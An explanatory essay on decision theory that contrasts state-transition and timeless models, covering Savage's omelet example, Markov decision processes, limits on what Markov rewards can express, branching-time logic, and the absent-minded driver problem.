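# Temporal and timeless models of decision, and uncertainty about one's own place in the world

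## What is the dispute about?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Applying the theory requires a description of the situation, and two kinds are common. A state-transition model describes the world at one moment, the actions available to the agent, and the probability of each state that could come next. A timeless model is built from complete histories of the world, with no moment marked as the present. The agent's actions are events in those histories, like any other.

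The two descriptions lead to the same advice for most everyday choices, but to different advice for agents that forget, have copies, or cannot tell what time it is. An older philosophical worry about the timeless picture is that if the whole history is already there, it is hard to see what remains to choose.

### An argument from 2009

The two models came into conflict in the comments on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. Wei Dai (2009), in *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, had argued that the standard theory of choice runs into difficulty when people are unsure where or when they are, because what happens at one place in a world can interfere with what happens at another. One commenter disagreed, arguing that maximising expected value presupposes that a person is in a world state and faces a set of possible future states, each with a probability.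 The commenter held that if those futures seem to interact, the person has described them badly, and that anyone who wants a different model must first produce a case that it handles better.

One proposed example has three buttons. Button A pays $100. Button B pays $1,000 if the money is still in its box. Button C destroys the $1,000, and C is pressed before B. A player who knows that the money is there prefers B to A. But if she cannot tell which press she is making, and the chance that it is the destructive one is large enough, A is the better choice, because C empties the box that holds B's payout. Other readers found this confusing, understandably, since a player who is choosing between A and B has not pressed C. One of them proposed a clearer game involving memory loss instead.

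A critic objected that the example involves different timelines, not different world states, and that the problem should go away if the timelines are written in a suitable temporal logic and people can choose between them. The next commenter argued that if worlds are "4D crystals" of timelines, two agents at different times are not much different from two agents at the same time. Someone then protested that nobody should expect a model based on state transitions to keep working after a switch to a timeless one. The protester argued that a crystal has no time, and therefore no decisions or expectation, which leaves it unclear what "optimization" could be. If it means selecting the best timeline, the protester could not see who would be any better off. The protester left, complaining of downvotes, and the exchange ended with a one-line reply that there is still subjective uncertainty in 4D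 crystals.

Nobody in the thread worked any of this out in detail, but the protest lists several losses and the one-line reply addresses only the loss of expectation. Whether the reply succeeds even on that point depends on what a probability is.

### The vocabulary

A credence is an agent's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is slightly more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain. In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) based his theory of decision on this personal notion of probability. He allowed that two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different credences. He contrasted this notion with objectivistic views, which apply probability only to repeatable processes such as coin tosses. On those views, a single proposition has either no probability, or probability 1 if it is true and 0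 if it is false.

In the crystals example, if the history of the world is fixed, it either contains rain tomorrow or does not, and someone who holds the objectivistic view may well conclude that there is nothing to form an expectation about. That conclusion does not follow if probabilities are credences, because the person under the evening sky still does not know whether it will rain. Savage's own list of things a person might be uncertain about includes the temperature in Chicago at noon yesterday, which is already settled.

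The orthodox rule is to prefer the option with the highest expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how good the agent considers it, and the expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with holidays. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. A lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam then has an expected utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. If the traveller is indifferent between the ticket and a trip to Bangkok, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 for her.

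A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each situation the agent can tell apart from the others. "Take the umbrella if the sky is grey, leave it if the sky is blue" is a policy for someone who can see the sky. Someone who leaves home before dawn cannot tell which colour the sky is, so her policy has to be the same for both.

A timeline is a complete history of a world from beginning to end. We can think of a whole football match as a small timeline. The half-time score describes a single moment in the match, and many different matches have a score of 1–1 at half-time.

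The block universe is the view that past, present and future events all exist, as parts of one four-dimensional whole. According to the philosopher Jenann Ismael's *The Open Universe*, people before the twentieth century usually imagined the universe as spread out in space and unfolding in time, with a fixed past and an open future. Relativity then presented space and time as a single four-dimensional manifold of events. In a block universe, next month's dental appointment exists just as last month's does, in roughly the way that Edinburgh exists for someone in London. The "4D crystal" of the 2009 thread is the same idea.

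Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about who, where or when one is within a world. For example, a person who wakes in a dark room may not know whether it is three in the morning or six, even if she knows exactly how the night goes, including when the heating comes on and when the first bus passes. In *Indexical Uncertainty*, the economist Robin Hanson (2006) discussed a stranger case on a mailing list, that of someone who is not sure whether he is Napoleon. His correspondent objected that being too confused to know who one is does not show that one could have been Napoleon, and added that a rock does not know it is a rock either. Hanson replied that to work out what such a person should reasonably believe, one has to include the possibilities that the person himself is considering.

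In the 2009 thread, the critic of the button game complained that it contained "temporal uncertainty" and no indexical uncertainty. That distinction is hard to maintain. *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location* (2017) treats not knowing one's own place in time as a matter of indexical belief. The woman in the dark room shows why, since she doesn't know what time it is now, and no list of dated events supplies the answer.

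### Two things called a state

The commenter who tied expectation to a present state and a set of future ones mistook one family of models for the whole subject. This is an easy mistake to make because "state" has two meanings. A momentary state is everything relevant about a system at one time, like the position on a chessboard between moves. Savage's state of nature is a description of whatever the person is concerned about, "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", and it need not be a snapshot. His examples include whether a particular egg is rotten, the noon temperature at the site of Chicago on every day from the year 1 to the year 4000, and the entire past, present and future history of the universe.

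He notes that his theory makes no formal reference to time. He treats the date as part of the event, so he would say that the event "Lincoln's assassination in 1865" simply obtains, not that the event "Lincoln's assassination" occurred in 1865.

Savage's best-known example is an omelet. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and a sixth egg beside the bowl will go to waste if nobody uses it. The cook can choose among three acts, and the sixth egg has two possible states.

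| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

Formally, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. To find an act's expected utility, the cook weights the utility of each consequence in its row by her credence in the corresponding state, good egg or rotten egg, and adds the results. The model includes no transitions between states. The egg's condition was settled before she came into the kitchen, and it does not change as she acts.

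Savage handles decisions that lead to further decisions by treating the whole chain as a single choice of policy. For example, if a rotten egg ruins the bowl, the cook must find something else for breakfast. Savage includes that later decision in the original list of acts by replacing "break it into the bowl" with several entries, such as "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Acts and decisions are then as timeless as events.

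Decision theory as such therefore does not rest on transitions, since neither Savage's theory nor the holiday lottery does. The commenter's claim still has some merit, most obviously in practice. Carried to its extreme, Savage's approach would have everyone choose now one detailed policy for the rest of life. He calls this "utterly ridiculous" and observes that people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. His theory applies to small worlds, which are problems cut down until a person really can choose a complete policy in advance, and he admits that he has no general rule for cutting them down. *Making decisions in large worlds* insists on this restriction and argues that a general account of rational choice under uncertainty has to look beyond Bayesian decision theory, the approach that works with credences and expected utilities. The same practical difficulty makes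 state-transition models attractive, because they let an agent deal with some of its problems as they arise.

A state of nature also differs from a timeline, because the state of the egg leaves the cook's act open, while a timeline includes both the egg and the act. The six cells of the table therefore correspond to six short timelines, and the cook's choice settles which row the actual timeline lies in. Savage's largest example, the whole history of the universe, doesn't fit this distinction well. Taken literally, it would include the cook's own decision, but a state that has to be paired with every available act cannot already contain one of them. (Savage's own complaint was that the example is vague.) His theory doesn't need a moving present, but it keeps the chooser outside the thing she is uncertain about, whereas the crystals of 2009 include her.

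### Three proposals that go by the name "timeless"

Some of the heat in the 2009 exchange came from the word "timeless", which can stand for at least three different proposals:

- All times are equally real.
- An agent's preferences should rank whole timelines.
- An agent should choose a whole policy and act on it, without revising the choice after learning which situation has come about.

People often meet these as a package, but accepting one commits nobody to the others.

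Physicists dispute whether all times are real. Ellis and Rothman (2009), in *Time and Spacetime*, propose a "crystallizing" block universe in which the future is completely different in nature from the past. Where quantum effects matter, the future is uncertain until an irreversible process called state-vector reduction settles one outcome. Even if they are right, a young woman choosing a career can prefer a life that begins badly and ends well to one with the same good and bad years in the opposite order. That is a preference between whole timelines, and she can hold it while believing that neither life exists yet. Thomason (2007), in *Truth After the Fact in Indeterminist Tense Logic*, discusses a logic that allows for this, based on branching models of time in which one momentary state has several possible futures. Each path through the branches is a complete history, and an agent can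 rank the paths. Perhaps this is the "suitable temporal logic" that the critic in the thread had in mind.

The reverse combination is just as possible. A patient whose painful operation falls on a Tuesday might wake unsure whether it is Monday or Wednesday, and hope very much that it is Wednesday. The timeline is the same in either case, so no ranking of timelines can express his hope. He can have this hope even if he firmly believes in the block universe, in which Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday all exist.

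Choosing policies without updating is a further step. Savage treats the choice of a policy as a single decision and takes no position on whether the future exists. People who plan ahead can also reconsider later. A cook who planned on toast can think again once the bowl is ruined, and will normally choose toast again. Refusing to update makes a difference only when the later judgement would disagree with the plan. Dai's commenters split over a case of that kind, in which a person has lost a coin toss and is asked for $100. Had the coin landed the other way, the person would have received $10,000, but only if they were willing to pay the $100 after losing. One side argued that we should compare whole strategies, so that there is "only one global decision". An opponent would keep the money because the game is over. Neither argument depends on whether the future is real, so a believer in the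 block universe could accept either.

Ranking timelines and refusing to update also separate. An agent can rank whole timelines, cross out those that its evidence rules out, and choose the act with the highest expected utility over the rest. That agent updates like anyone else. A gambler who cares only about the cash in his pocket at closing time, on the other hand, can fix a staking plan at the door and keep to it whatever he learns at the table. How the evening went is nothing to him. (Strictly speaking, he does rank evenings, with a tie between any two that end on the same sum. Ranking whole timelines is a substantial proposal only when the route matters as well as the end.)

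*Against Time in Agent Models* (johnswentworth, 2022) is a later and more modest use of the idea than any of these. It objects to placing all events on a single timeline. In a system with many parts working in parallel, some events come before others, but some pairs have no order, such as one cook's chopping and another's stirring in separate kitchens. The natural picture is a graph of arrows without loops. It keeps before and after without a universal clock, and leaves open what exists, what to prefer and whether to update.

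The 2009 protest looks weaker once the proposals are separated. A block universe does contain time, as one of its four dimensions, but it has no privileged present. The objection that it contains no decisions is more serious, because it depends on whether an act can be part of a fixed history and still be up to the agent. "Whose problem does that solve?" is a fair question about ranking timelines, but it would be just as fair if the future were open.

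## How is one decision written as state transitions and as whole timelines?

The 2009 commenter who tied expectation to a present state and its possible successors was describing, in outline, a Markov decision process. This is the standard state-transition model. It came out of operations research in the 1950s, and people now use it in fields from ecology to telecommunications. It has four ingredients:

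- a set of momentary states
- a set of actions
- for every state s and action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′
- a reward R(s, a), which is a number for how good it is to do a in s

The name comes from the mathematician Andrey Markov and means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and the action.

The owner of a workshop has an ageing machine and a large order to fill tomorrow. This evening she can have the machine repaired or leave it alone. A repair costs 10 and cuts the chance that the machine breaks overnight from 0.5 to 0.1. In the morning she checks whether it works, then either runs it or sells it for scrap. A working machine earns 100 if she runs it, and a broken one earns nothing. The scrap dealer pays 30 for the machine whether or not it works. We can treat these sums as utilities.

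### Working backwards

Backward induction solves the problem from its last decision. If the machine works in the morning, running it earns 100 and scrapping it earns 30, so that state is worth 100. If the machine is broken, running it earns 0 and scrapping it earns 30, so that state is worth 30. The owner can now forget about the morning's options and carry only these two numbers back to the evening:

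Repair: −10 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 30 = 83

Leave: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 65

She should have it repaired. The general form of this step is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

V(s), the value of a state, is the most that an agent in s can expect from there on. The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The equation defines the value of today's state in terms of the values of tomorrow's states, so the calculation starts on the last day. When a problem has no last day, modellers usually multiply the sum by a discount factor slightly below 1 to keep the total finite. They can then start from any guess at the values and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

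At no point does the owner consider a complete course of events. Each step looks one transition ahead.

### Adding up timelines

In the timeless version, a timeline consists of what the owner does in the evening, whether the machine works in the morning, and what she does then. Each of the eight possible timelines has a utility as a whole. For example, "repair, works, run" has a utility of 100 − 10 = 90, and "repair, broken, run" has a utility of −10.

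A policy has to cover three situations: the evening, a morning with a working machine, and a morning with a broken one. With two options in each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. (That the number of timelines is also eight is a coincidence.) Each policy gives every timeline a probability. A timeline that contains an act the policy does not prescribe gets probability 0. For any other timeline, we multiply the probabilities of its transitions. The expected utility of a policy π is then a sum over timelines τ:

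EU(π) = Σ P(τ | π) × U(τ)

| Evening | If it works | If it is broken | Probability × utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Run | Scrap | 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 | 83 |
| Repair | Run | Run | 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) | 80 |
| Repair | Scrap | Scrap | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 | 20 |
| Repair | Scrap | Run | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−10) | 17 |
| Leave | Run | Scrap | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 | 65 |
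| Leave | Run | Run | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 | 50 |
| Leave | Scrap | Scrap | 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 30 | 30 |
| Leave | Scrap | Run | 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 | 15 |

The best policy scores 83, as before, and the best policy without a repair scores 65. Nothing in the table marks the evening as the present. The owner's accountant could draw up the table a year later, after the machine is gone, and get the same figures.

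The two results match because the plan for a working machine doesn't constrain the plan for a broken one. Every policy that begins with a repair has an expected utility of −10 + 0.9 × (what the plan earns with a working machine) + 0.1 × (what it earns with a broken one). Maximizing each part separately, as backward induction does, therefore maximizes the sum. The same reasoning applies at every stage of a longer problem.

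The two models differ in how much computation they require. For a machine with ten possible conditions and two options a day for twenty days, backward induction compares 20 × 10 × 2 = 400 options. A table of every policy would have 2 to the power of 200 rows, or about 1.6 × 10^60, which is too many to ever write out. In ordinary cases, the sum over timelines defines the best policy, and the state-transition model provides a fast way to find it.

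### What the agreement depends on

The proof assumes that the owner remembers what she has done, but it doesn't require her to see everything. Suppose the machine sits in a sealed housing, so that in the morning she can't tell whether it works. If she had it repaired, she has a credence of 0.9 that it does. Running it is then worth 90 and scrapping it 30, which makes the evening's repair worth 80 in total. The table gives the same result, since she can now follow only the policies that prescribe the same act for a working and a broken machine, and the best of those also scores 80. Looking inside the housing would therefore be worth 3. But she arrives at 0.9 by remembering the repair. An owner who has forgotten what she did in the evening, or who can't tell whether she has already made the morning's decision, can no longer solve the morning as a separate problem.

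The proof also assumes that she maximises expected utility. Without that assumption, comparing whole policies and working by backward induction can lead to opposite choices about the repair. Suppose a very cautious owner scores each plan by its average result minus three times the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread. If she compares whole policies, the best is to skip the repair and scrap the machine whatever its condition, which earns 30 for certain and so scores 30. The policy that was best before now scores only 83 − 3 × 21 = 20. But if the machine works in the morning, no uncertainty is left, so by her own rule she runs it for 100 instead of scrapping it for 30. Backward induction takes into account that she will run a working machine and scrap a broken one. She therefore scores the repair at 20 and leaving the machine alone at 65 − 3 × 35 = −40, and pays for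 the repair.

The model also implicitly assumes that the probabilities depend on what she does and not on what she plans to do, since P(s′ | s, a) includes the act but not the policy. If the scrap dealer could foresee her whole plan and set his price by it, changing the morning's part of the plan would alter what she faces in the evening, and she could no longer evaluate the two parts separately.

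### Folding the past into the state

The past often matters, but a model can still meet the Markov restriction by including the relevant history in the present state. In chess, for example, the position of the pieces does not settle which moves are legal, because a player whose king has already moved may not castle. Chess programmers therefore store castling rights along with the position, so that the next state depends only on the present one.

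Any dependence on the past can be handled in the same way. If the scrap dealer pays 50 instead of 30 for a freshly repaired machine, "broken" is no longer an adequate state, because a broken machine can be worth either sum. Backward induction works as before if the owner splits "broken" into "broken after a repair" and "broken without one", and likewise splits "working". The expected value of the repair is then −10 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 85. The split increases the number of states from three to five and the number of policies from eight to 32.

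The sealed machine was the same kind of case, because the owner's state in the morning was her credence that the machine worked. Researchers who study agents with poor sensors routinely replace the hidden state of the world with a belief state and apply the Bellman equation to that.

In the extreme case, the state is a record of everything that has happened so far. A state-transition model can then handle any way of valuing timelines, including a preference for a life that ends well over one that merely began well. The modeller sets every reward to zero except the last, which equals the utility of the whole timeline. But a process with ten conditions and two actions has about ten trillion possible histories after ten steps, so the model loses the compactness that made it attractive. The agent must also have access to the record, which brings back the assumption about memory.

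### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines how much one loses by leaving the state as it is in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Many people in that field accept the "reward hypothesis", that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising an expected sum of rewards. The paper tests this by imagining a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who will maximise whatever reward function she gives him. Alice's task may be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of timelines of a fixed length. Her rewards may depend on the present state, the action and the next state, but not on the history.

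Abel and colleagues prove that each of these kinds of task includes cases for which no such reward function exists. One of their examples asks Bob to take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Similarly, a driver might pass two filling stations and need to fill up at exactly one of them, where the state records only which station she is at. If each station has one reward for stopping and another for driving on, the value of "stop at both" plus the value of "stop at neither" equals the value of "first only" plus the value of "second only", because both totals contain the same four rewards. If the two acceptable policies are tied for best, the other two must be just as good, since neither can be better and their total is the same. Letting the acceptable policies differ in value doesn't help, because if both of them beat both of the bad ones, the totals could not be equal.

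Another example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies are acceptable, and no Markov reward ranks those four above all the rest.

A small experiment suggests that these results apply beyond contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and counted how many of them a reward function could express. The share was below 100 per cent in nearly every setting and fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, though they warn that such trends may be specific to the environments they used. The check is fast. It turns the task into a set of linear inequalities and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. Alice also has to know which environment Bob will work in, because a task can be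 expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward function expresses it in both.

State transitions can express the same goals as timelines if the state records enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the limits apply to rewards that are Markov in the same state space that supports the transitions. That space only has to be rich enough to predict what happens next, so it may well leave out information needed to express what Alice wants. If the state also records whether the driver has already filled up, Alice can reward her for arriving after exactly one stop. For the robot, the state needs to record its first direction.

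This fix does not work for other examples in the paper, but the timeless model cannot handle them either. In one of them, Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state that Bob never reaches. Each timeline has the same probability under both policies, so no utility function on timelines could separate them, and it isn't obvious that anything is wrong with that. Alice cares in this case about Bob's dispositions, which do not show in anything that happens.

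Later work draws the boundary more exactly. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) lists three recent papers that give necessary and sufficient conditions for a certain type of task to have a certain type of reward. One starts from the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, under which a person's preferences amount to maximising expected utility. It adds two axioms and one assumption to obtain the exact conditions for a Markov reward whose discount may vary from one transition to another. The 2024 paper itself derives conditions for policy orderings that come from several objectives at once, from attitudes to risk, or from "modal" considerations, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. The cautious workshop owner's task is risk-sensitive. Her rule depends on how results spread across timelines, so a longer record of any single timeline does not capture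 it.

### The proposal to use a temporal logic

Abel and colleagues mention that a task can also be specified as a formula of temporal logic, which a timeline either satisfies or fails. The critic who in 2009 wanted a temporal logic for the button game had something like this in mind.

In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced a suitable logic for checking programs, and a family of logics has grown from it. A run of a program is a sequence of states, and each formula is true or false of a sequence. Formulas can use words such as "eventually", "always" and "until", as well as "and" and "not". The driver's task can be written as "she eventually fills up, and after that she never fills up again".

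The rule that caused trouble in the button game, that pressing B has a payoff if nobody has pressed C before, is just as easy to write down. The critic was right on this point. Once we assign payoffs to whole timelines, we don't need to work out what pressing B is worth "by itself", and the interference between the presses is just a fact about the order of events.

But the player cannot choose freely between timelines. She doesn't know which press she is making, so she can't plan to do one thing at the first press and another at the second. A different commenter on *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* added that not knowing where one is becomes a constraint on whole strategies. Formulas about single timelines neither contain nor imply that constraint.

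Linear temporal logic, the kind just described, also cannot express that things could have gone differently, because it evaluates one sequence at a time. Expressing that requires branching time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025), the idea first appears in a letter Saul Kripke wrote to the logician Arthur Prior in September 1958, and Prior developed it through the 1960s. In this model, moments form a tree that branches only towards the future. A history, or complete path through the tree, corresponds to a timeline.

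The workshop makes a small tree with one moment in the evening, four in the morning and eight histories. The Markov model had only two states in the morning, because it treats a machine that broke after a repair and one that broke without a repair as the same. In a tree they are different moments, since every moment has exactly one past. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, insist that moments are concrete events but grant that the same "state" could have come about in incompatible ways. A moment is therefore a state together with its entire past.

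A tree by itself does not show which forks are up to the agent. The fork between repairing and not repairing looks just like the fork between the machine's lasting the night and its breaking. Belnap and his colleagues added this distinction in a logic of "seeing to it that", which Müller (2014), in *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action*, describes as built on the theory of branching histories. An agent's options at a moment divide the histories that pass through that moment into groups, and acting confines the future to one group. By repairing the machine, the owner keeps four histories and rules out four. She sees to it that the machine gets a repair, but not that it works, because it is broken in some of the histories she has kept. The philosopher John Horty later assigned values to the histories and used them to say what an agent ought to do.

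This comes close to a decision theory, but it still lacks probabilities, which the owner needs. In the evening, just after deciding, she might say, "The machine will work in the morning." Prior explored a reading of "will" on which this sentence is true only if the machine works on every history that is still open. On that reading, it is false with or without a repair. Richmond Thomason proposed that such a sentence is true if it holds on all the open histories, false if it fails on all of them, and otherwise neither, so here it is neither true nor false in both cases. The repair raises the machine's chance of working from 0.5 to 0.9, but neither reading reflects that difference.

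### Does the "now" come back?

Prior's other reading, called "Ockhamist" after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, suits decision theory better. On this reading, a sentence about the future is true or false relative to a moment and a history that passes through that moment. At this evening's moment, "The machine will work" is true on the histories where it works and false on the others.

Logicians have found it hard to apply this to everyday speech. Müller explains that the context in which someone speaks determines a moment, but normally many histories run through that moment and the context doesn't determine which one to use. Some logicians mark a single history as the one that will really happen, which they call the "thin red line". Belnap and Mitchell Green objected that marking one history as real amounts to denying indeterminism. John MacFarlane prefers to make a claim's truth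 depend on when somebody assesses it, so that tomorrow we can rightly call today's forecast true, although it is neither true nor false when assessed today.

The difficulty hardly arises for the workshop owner, because she can decide by summing over all the histories without knowing which one is hers. Her credence that the machine will work is the total probability of the histories on which the Ockhamist sentence is true.

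The timeless model was supposed to do without a present, but in this logic no sentence about the future has a truth value until someone specifies a time. One could take this as a sign that the "now" is indispensable.

That would be a misreading of the formal theory. Belnap compares the moment and the history to the variable in "x is blue". The sentence has no truth value until x stands for something, but this gives no object a special status. Similarly, any moment on any history in an Ockhamist model can be the point of evaluation, and calling one of them the real present is a further claim. Philosophers on both sides of that question use the same trees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Storrs McCall, for instance, believes in a privileged present that moves up the tree while the branches it has passed by cease to exist. Others hold that one history exists in its entirety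 and treat the remaining branches as a useful fiction. A believer in the block universe would probably choose this second reading.

Belnap takes a third view, in which the whole tree is "the world" and a person at a moment has one world and many histories. (The timeless model uses "world" for a single history.) David Lewis objected that this makes nonsense of wondering about the future, because if one of my futures contains a sea fight tomorrow and another does not, then there will be a sea fight and there will not. Belnap and his co-authors answered that this conclusion is a contradiction on every history, and that it doesn't follow from each outcome being possible that each will happen. The probabilities and utilities in the workshop table are the same whichever side is right.

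Belnap (1992), in *Branching Space-Time*, also drops moments, because a moment is a slice through the entire universe and relativity gives no unique way of cutting such slices. He replaces them with point events, each at one place and time, ordered by which could causally affect which. Two events on the same history may then have no order, like the chopping and stirring in separate kitchens. Belnap uses the indexical "here-now" only to pick out the structure he is describing, which consists of the events we could reach from here-now by moving forwards or backwards along causal paths. After that he tries to avoid indexicals, and his definitions and proofs do not need them.

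The "now" matters again when somebody uses the model. Suppose the owner pins her best policy to the workshop wall: in the evening, repair; in the morning, run the machine if it works and scrap it if it doesn't. The notice is as timeless as the table, so to follow it she has to know whether it is evening or morning. Usually she can find out by looking out of the window. Temporal logic assumes that the context supplies the moment. The player with the three buttons has no such context to rely on. She may know every formula that is true of each timeline, and each timeline's probability under each policy, and still not know which press she is about to make.

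## When do forgetting and copying make the two models disagree?

In 2009, a reader proposed a clearer game in the comments on *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*. The player enters a room and presses one of two buttons, X or Y. An experimenter then erases her memory of the visit and sends her in again, and the second visit feels exactly like the first. Each press of X pays $100 with probability p. Each press of Y pays $150 with the same probability, but Y can pay only once in the game.

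Since she can't tell the visits apart, she can't plan to press one button first and the other one later. Unless she has a coin or some other source of randomness, she has only two policies. Pressing X twice is worth 2 × 100p = 200p. Pressing Y twice pays $150 unless both presses fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)², so it is worth

150 × [1 − (1 − p)²] = 300p − 150p²

Y is therefore the better policy only when p is below 2/3. If p is 0.5, Y earns $112.50 on average and X earns $100. If p is 0.9, Y earns $148.50 and X earns $180.

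Suppose she ignores policies and compares the buttons only for the current press. Y seems to offer the same chance of a larger sum, so it looks better for every p. The Axiom of Independence, the part of the standard theory that worried Dai, appears to support this. It requires someone who prefers A to B also to prefer "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C". Here A is $150, B is $100 and C is nothing. The reader who devised the game replied that a press of Y pays with a probability lower than p. A player who presses Y on both visits has a credence of 1/2 that this is her second visit, and if it is, there is a chance p that the prize has already gone. The press therefore pays with probability p × (1 − p/2), and 150p × (1 − p/2) exceeds 100p exactly when p is below 2/3.

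The game is consistent with the axiom, but it violates the assumption that a button has a value at one press regardless of what the player does at the other. The workshop owner could rely on that assumption because her plan for a working machine didn't constrain her plan for a broken one. The player can't, because her presses interact, since Y pays only once, and her amnesia forces her to treat them alike. The problem arises only when both conditions hold. If Y could pay twice, it would be the better button at each press, and forgetting would cost her nothing. If she remembered the first visit, "prize gone" would be part of the state, and backward induction would work. She would press Y first, then X if Y had paid and Y again if it had not. This plan is worth 300p − 50p², or $229.50 when p is 0.9.

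She can recover some of the loss by tossing a weighted coin to choose a button on each visit. If she presses Y with probability y each time, her expected winnings are 200p + 100py − 150p²y², which is highest at y = 1/(3p) whenever p is above 1/3. If p is 0.9, she should press Y about 37 per cent of the time, which gives expected winnings of $196.67. The coin helps because it sometimes makes her press different buttons on different visits, which she can't otherwise arrange.

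### The absent-minded driver

Economists had been arguing about a similar problem since the 1990s. A man in a bar plans his drive home. To get there he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at an exit he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, used this example to show that the usual model of a decision problem becomes ambiguous once agents forget. They call the driver's condition "absentmindedness", meaning that he can meet what is to him the same situation twice on one journey.

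Without a coin he must either always leave or always drive on, so he plans to drive on, for a payoff of 1. Then he reaches an exit. Given his plan, he has a credence of 1/2 that it is the first. Leaving now would have an expected payoff of 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, twice the payoff of his plan. He has learned nothing he didn't expect in the bar and his preferences are the same, yet he wants to change his mind. But a driver who leaves whenever he can must be at the first exit, where the payoff for leaving is 0, so if he thinks further he wants to drive on again.

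The puzzle remains when he has a coin. Let p be the probability that he drives on at any exit.

| Journey | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first exit | 1 − p | 0 |
| Leaves at the second exit | p(1 − p) | 4 |
| Drives past both | p² | 1 |

The expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². Its slope is 4 − 6p, so the best p is 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. To achieve this, he has to toss the coin at the exits. Tossing it once in the bar to choose between always leaving and always driving on only averages payoffs of 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein repeat the mathematician John Isbell's 1957 proof that randomising at the point of action can beat every fixed plan only when the agent is absentminded.

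Now he reaches an exit with p set at 2/3. In thirty such journeys he would see the first exit thirty times and the second about twenty times, so his credence that this is the first is 3/5. Suppose he reconsiders p, and assumes that the new value will apply here and at any exit still ahead. His expected payoff is then

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × [4(1 − p) + p] = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

which is highest at p = 1/3. Switching appears to raise his prospects from 1.6 to 1.8. With a credence of α in the first exit, the same reasoning recommends p = (7α − 3)/6α (or 0 if that is negative), and this agrees with the plan from the bar only if α is 1.

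The gain is not real, because a driver who uses 1/3 at every exit averages 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 per journey, the same as one who never leaves the highway. He also would not stay at 1/3. He would now reach the second exit less often, so his credence that he is at the first exit would rise to 3/4, and the formula would then give 1/2. If he keeps revising, he ends at p = 4/9, which Piccione and Rubinstein identify as the only policy that a driver reasoning in this way would not want to change. That policy averages about 1.19 per journey, compared with 1.33 for the plan he made at the bar.

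### Does he choose for one exit or for both?

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) found the example provocative but the analysis questionable, and denied that there was any paradox. They argued that a driver at one exit decides what he does there, not what he does at the other exit. They added that he knows any reasoning that convinces him at one exit would also convince him at the other.

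We can check the plan from the bar on this basis. The driver takes it as given that he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other exit, and compares his two actions at this one:

Leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Drive on: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Leaving and driving on are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. No other p passes the test, because leaving would be better if he expected to drive on with a probability above 2/3, and driving on would be better if he expected to do so with a probability below 2/3.

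The results match because a small change in p alters the expected payoff by the sum of its effects at each exit, weighted by the chance of getting there. Comparing single actions adds up the same effects with the same weights, so it finds the slope of 4p − 3p², which is zero at the best policy. Piccione and Rubinstein had proved in their own paper that an optimal policy always passes this test, and they credited conversations with Aumann and Roger Myerson for help with that part.

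The comparison also shows what is odd about the reasoning that led to 1/3. The driver treats his choice as settling more than one action but less than the whole policy. He applies his new p to this exit and the road ahead, but he still uses the old p to calculate the chance that he has already passed an exit.

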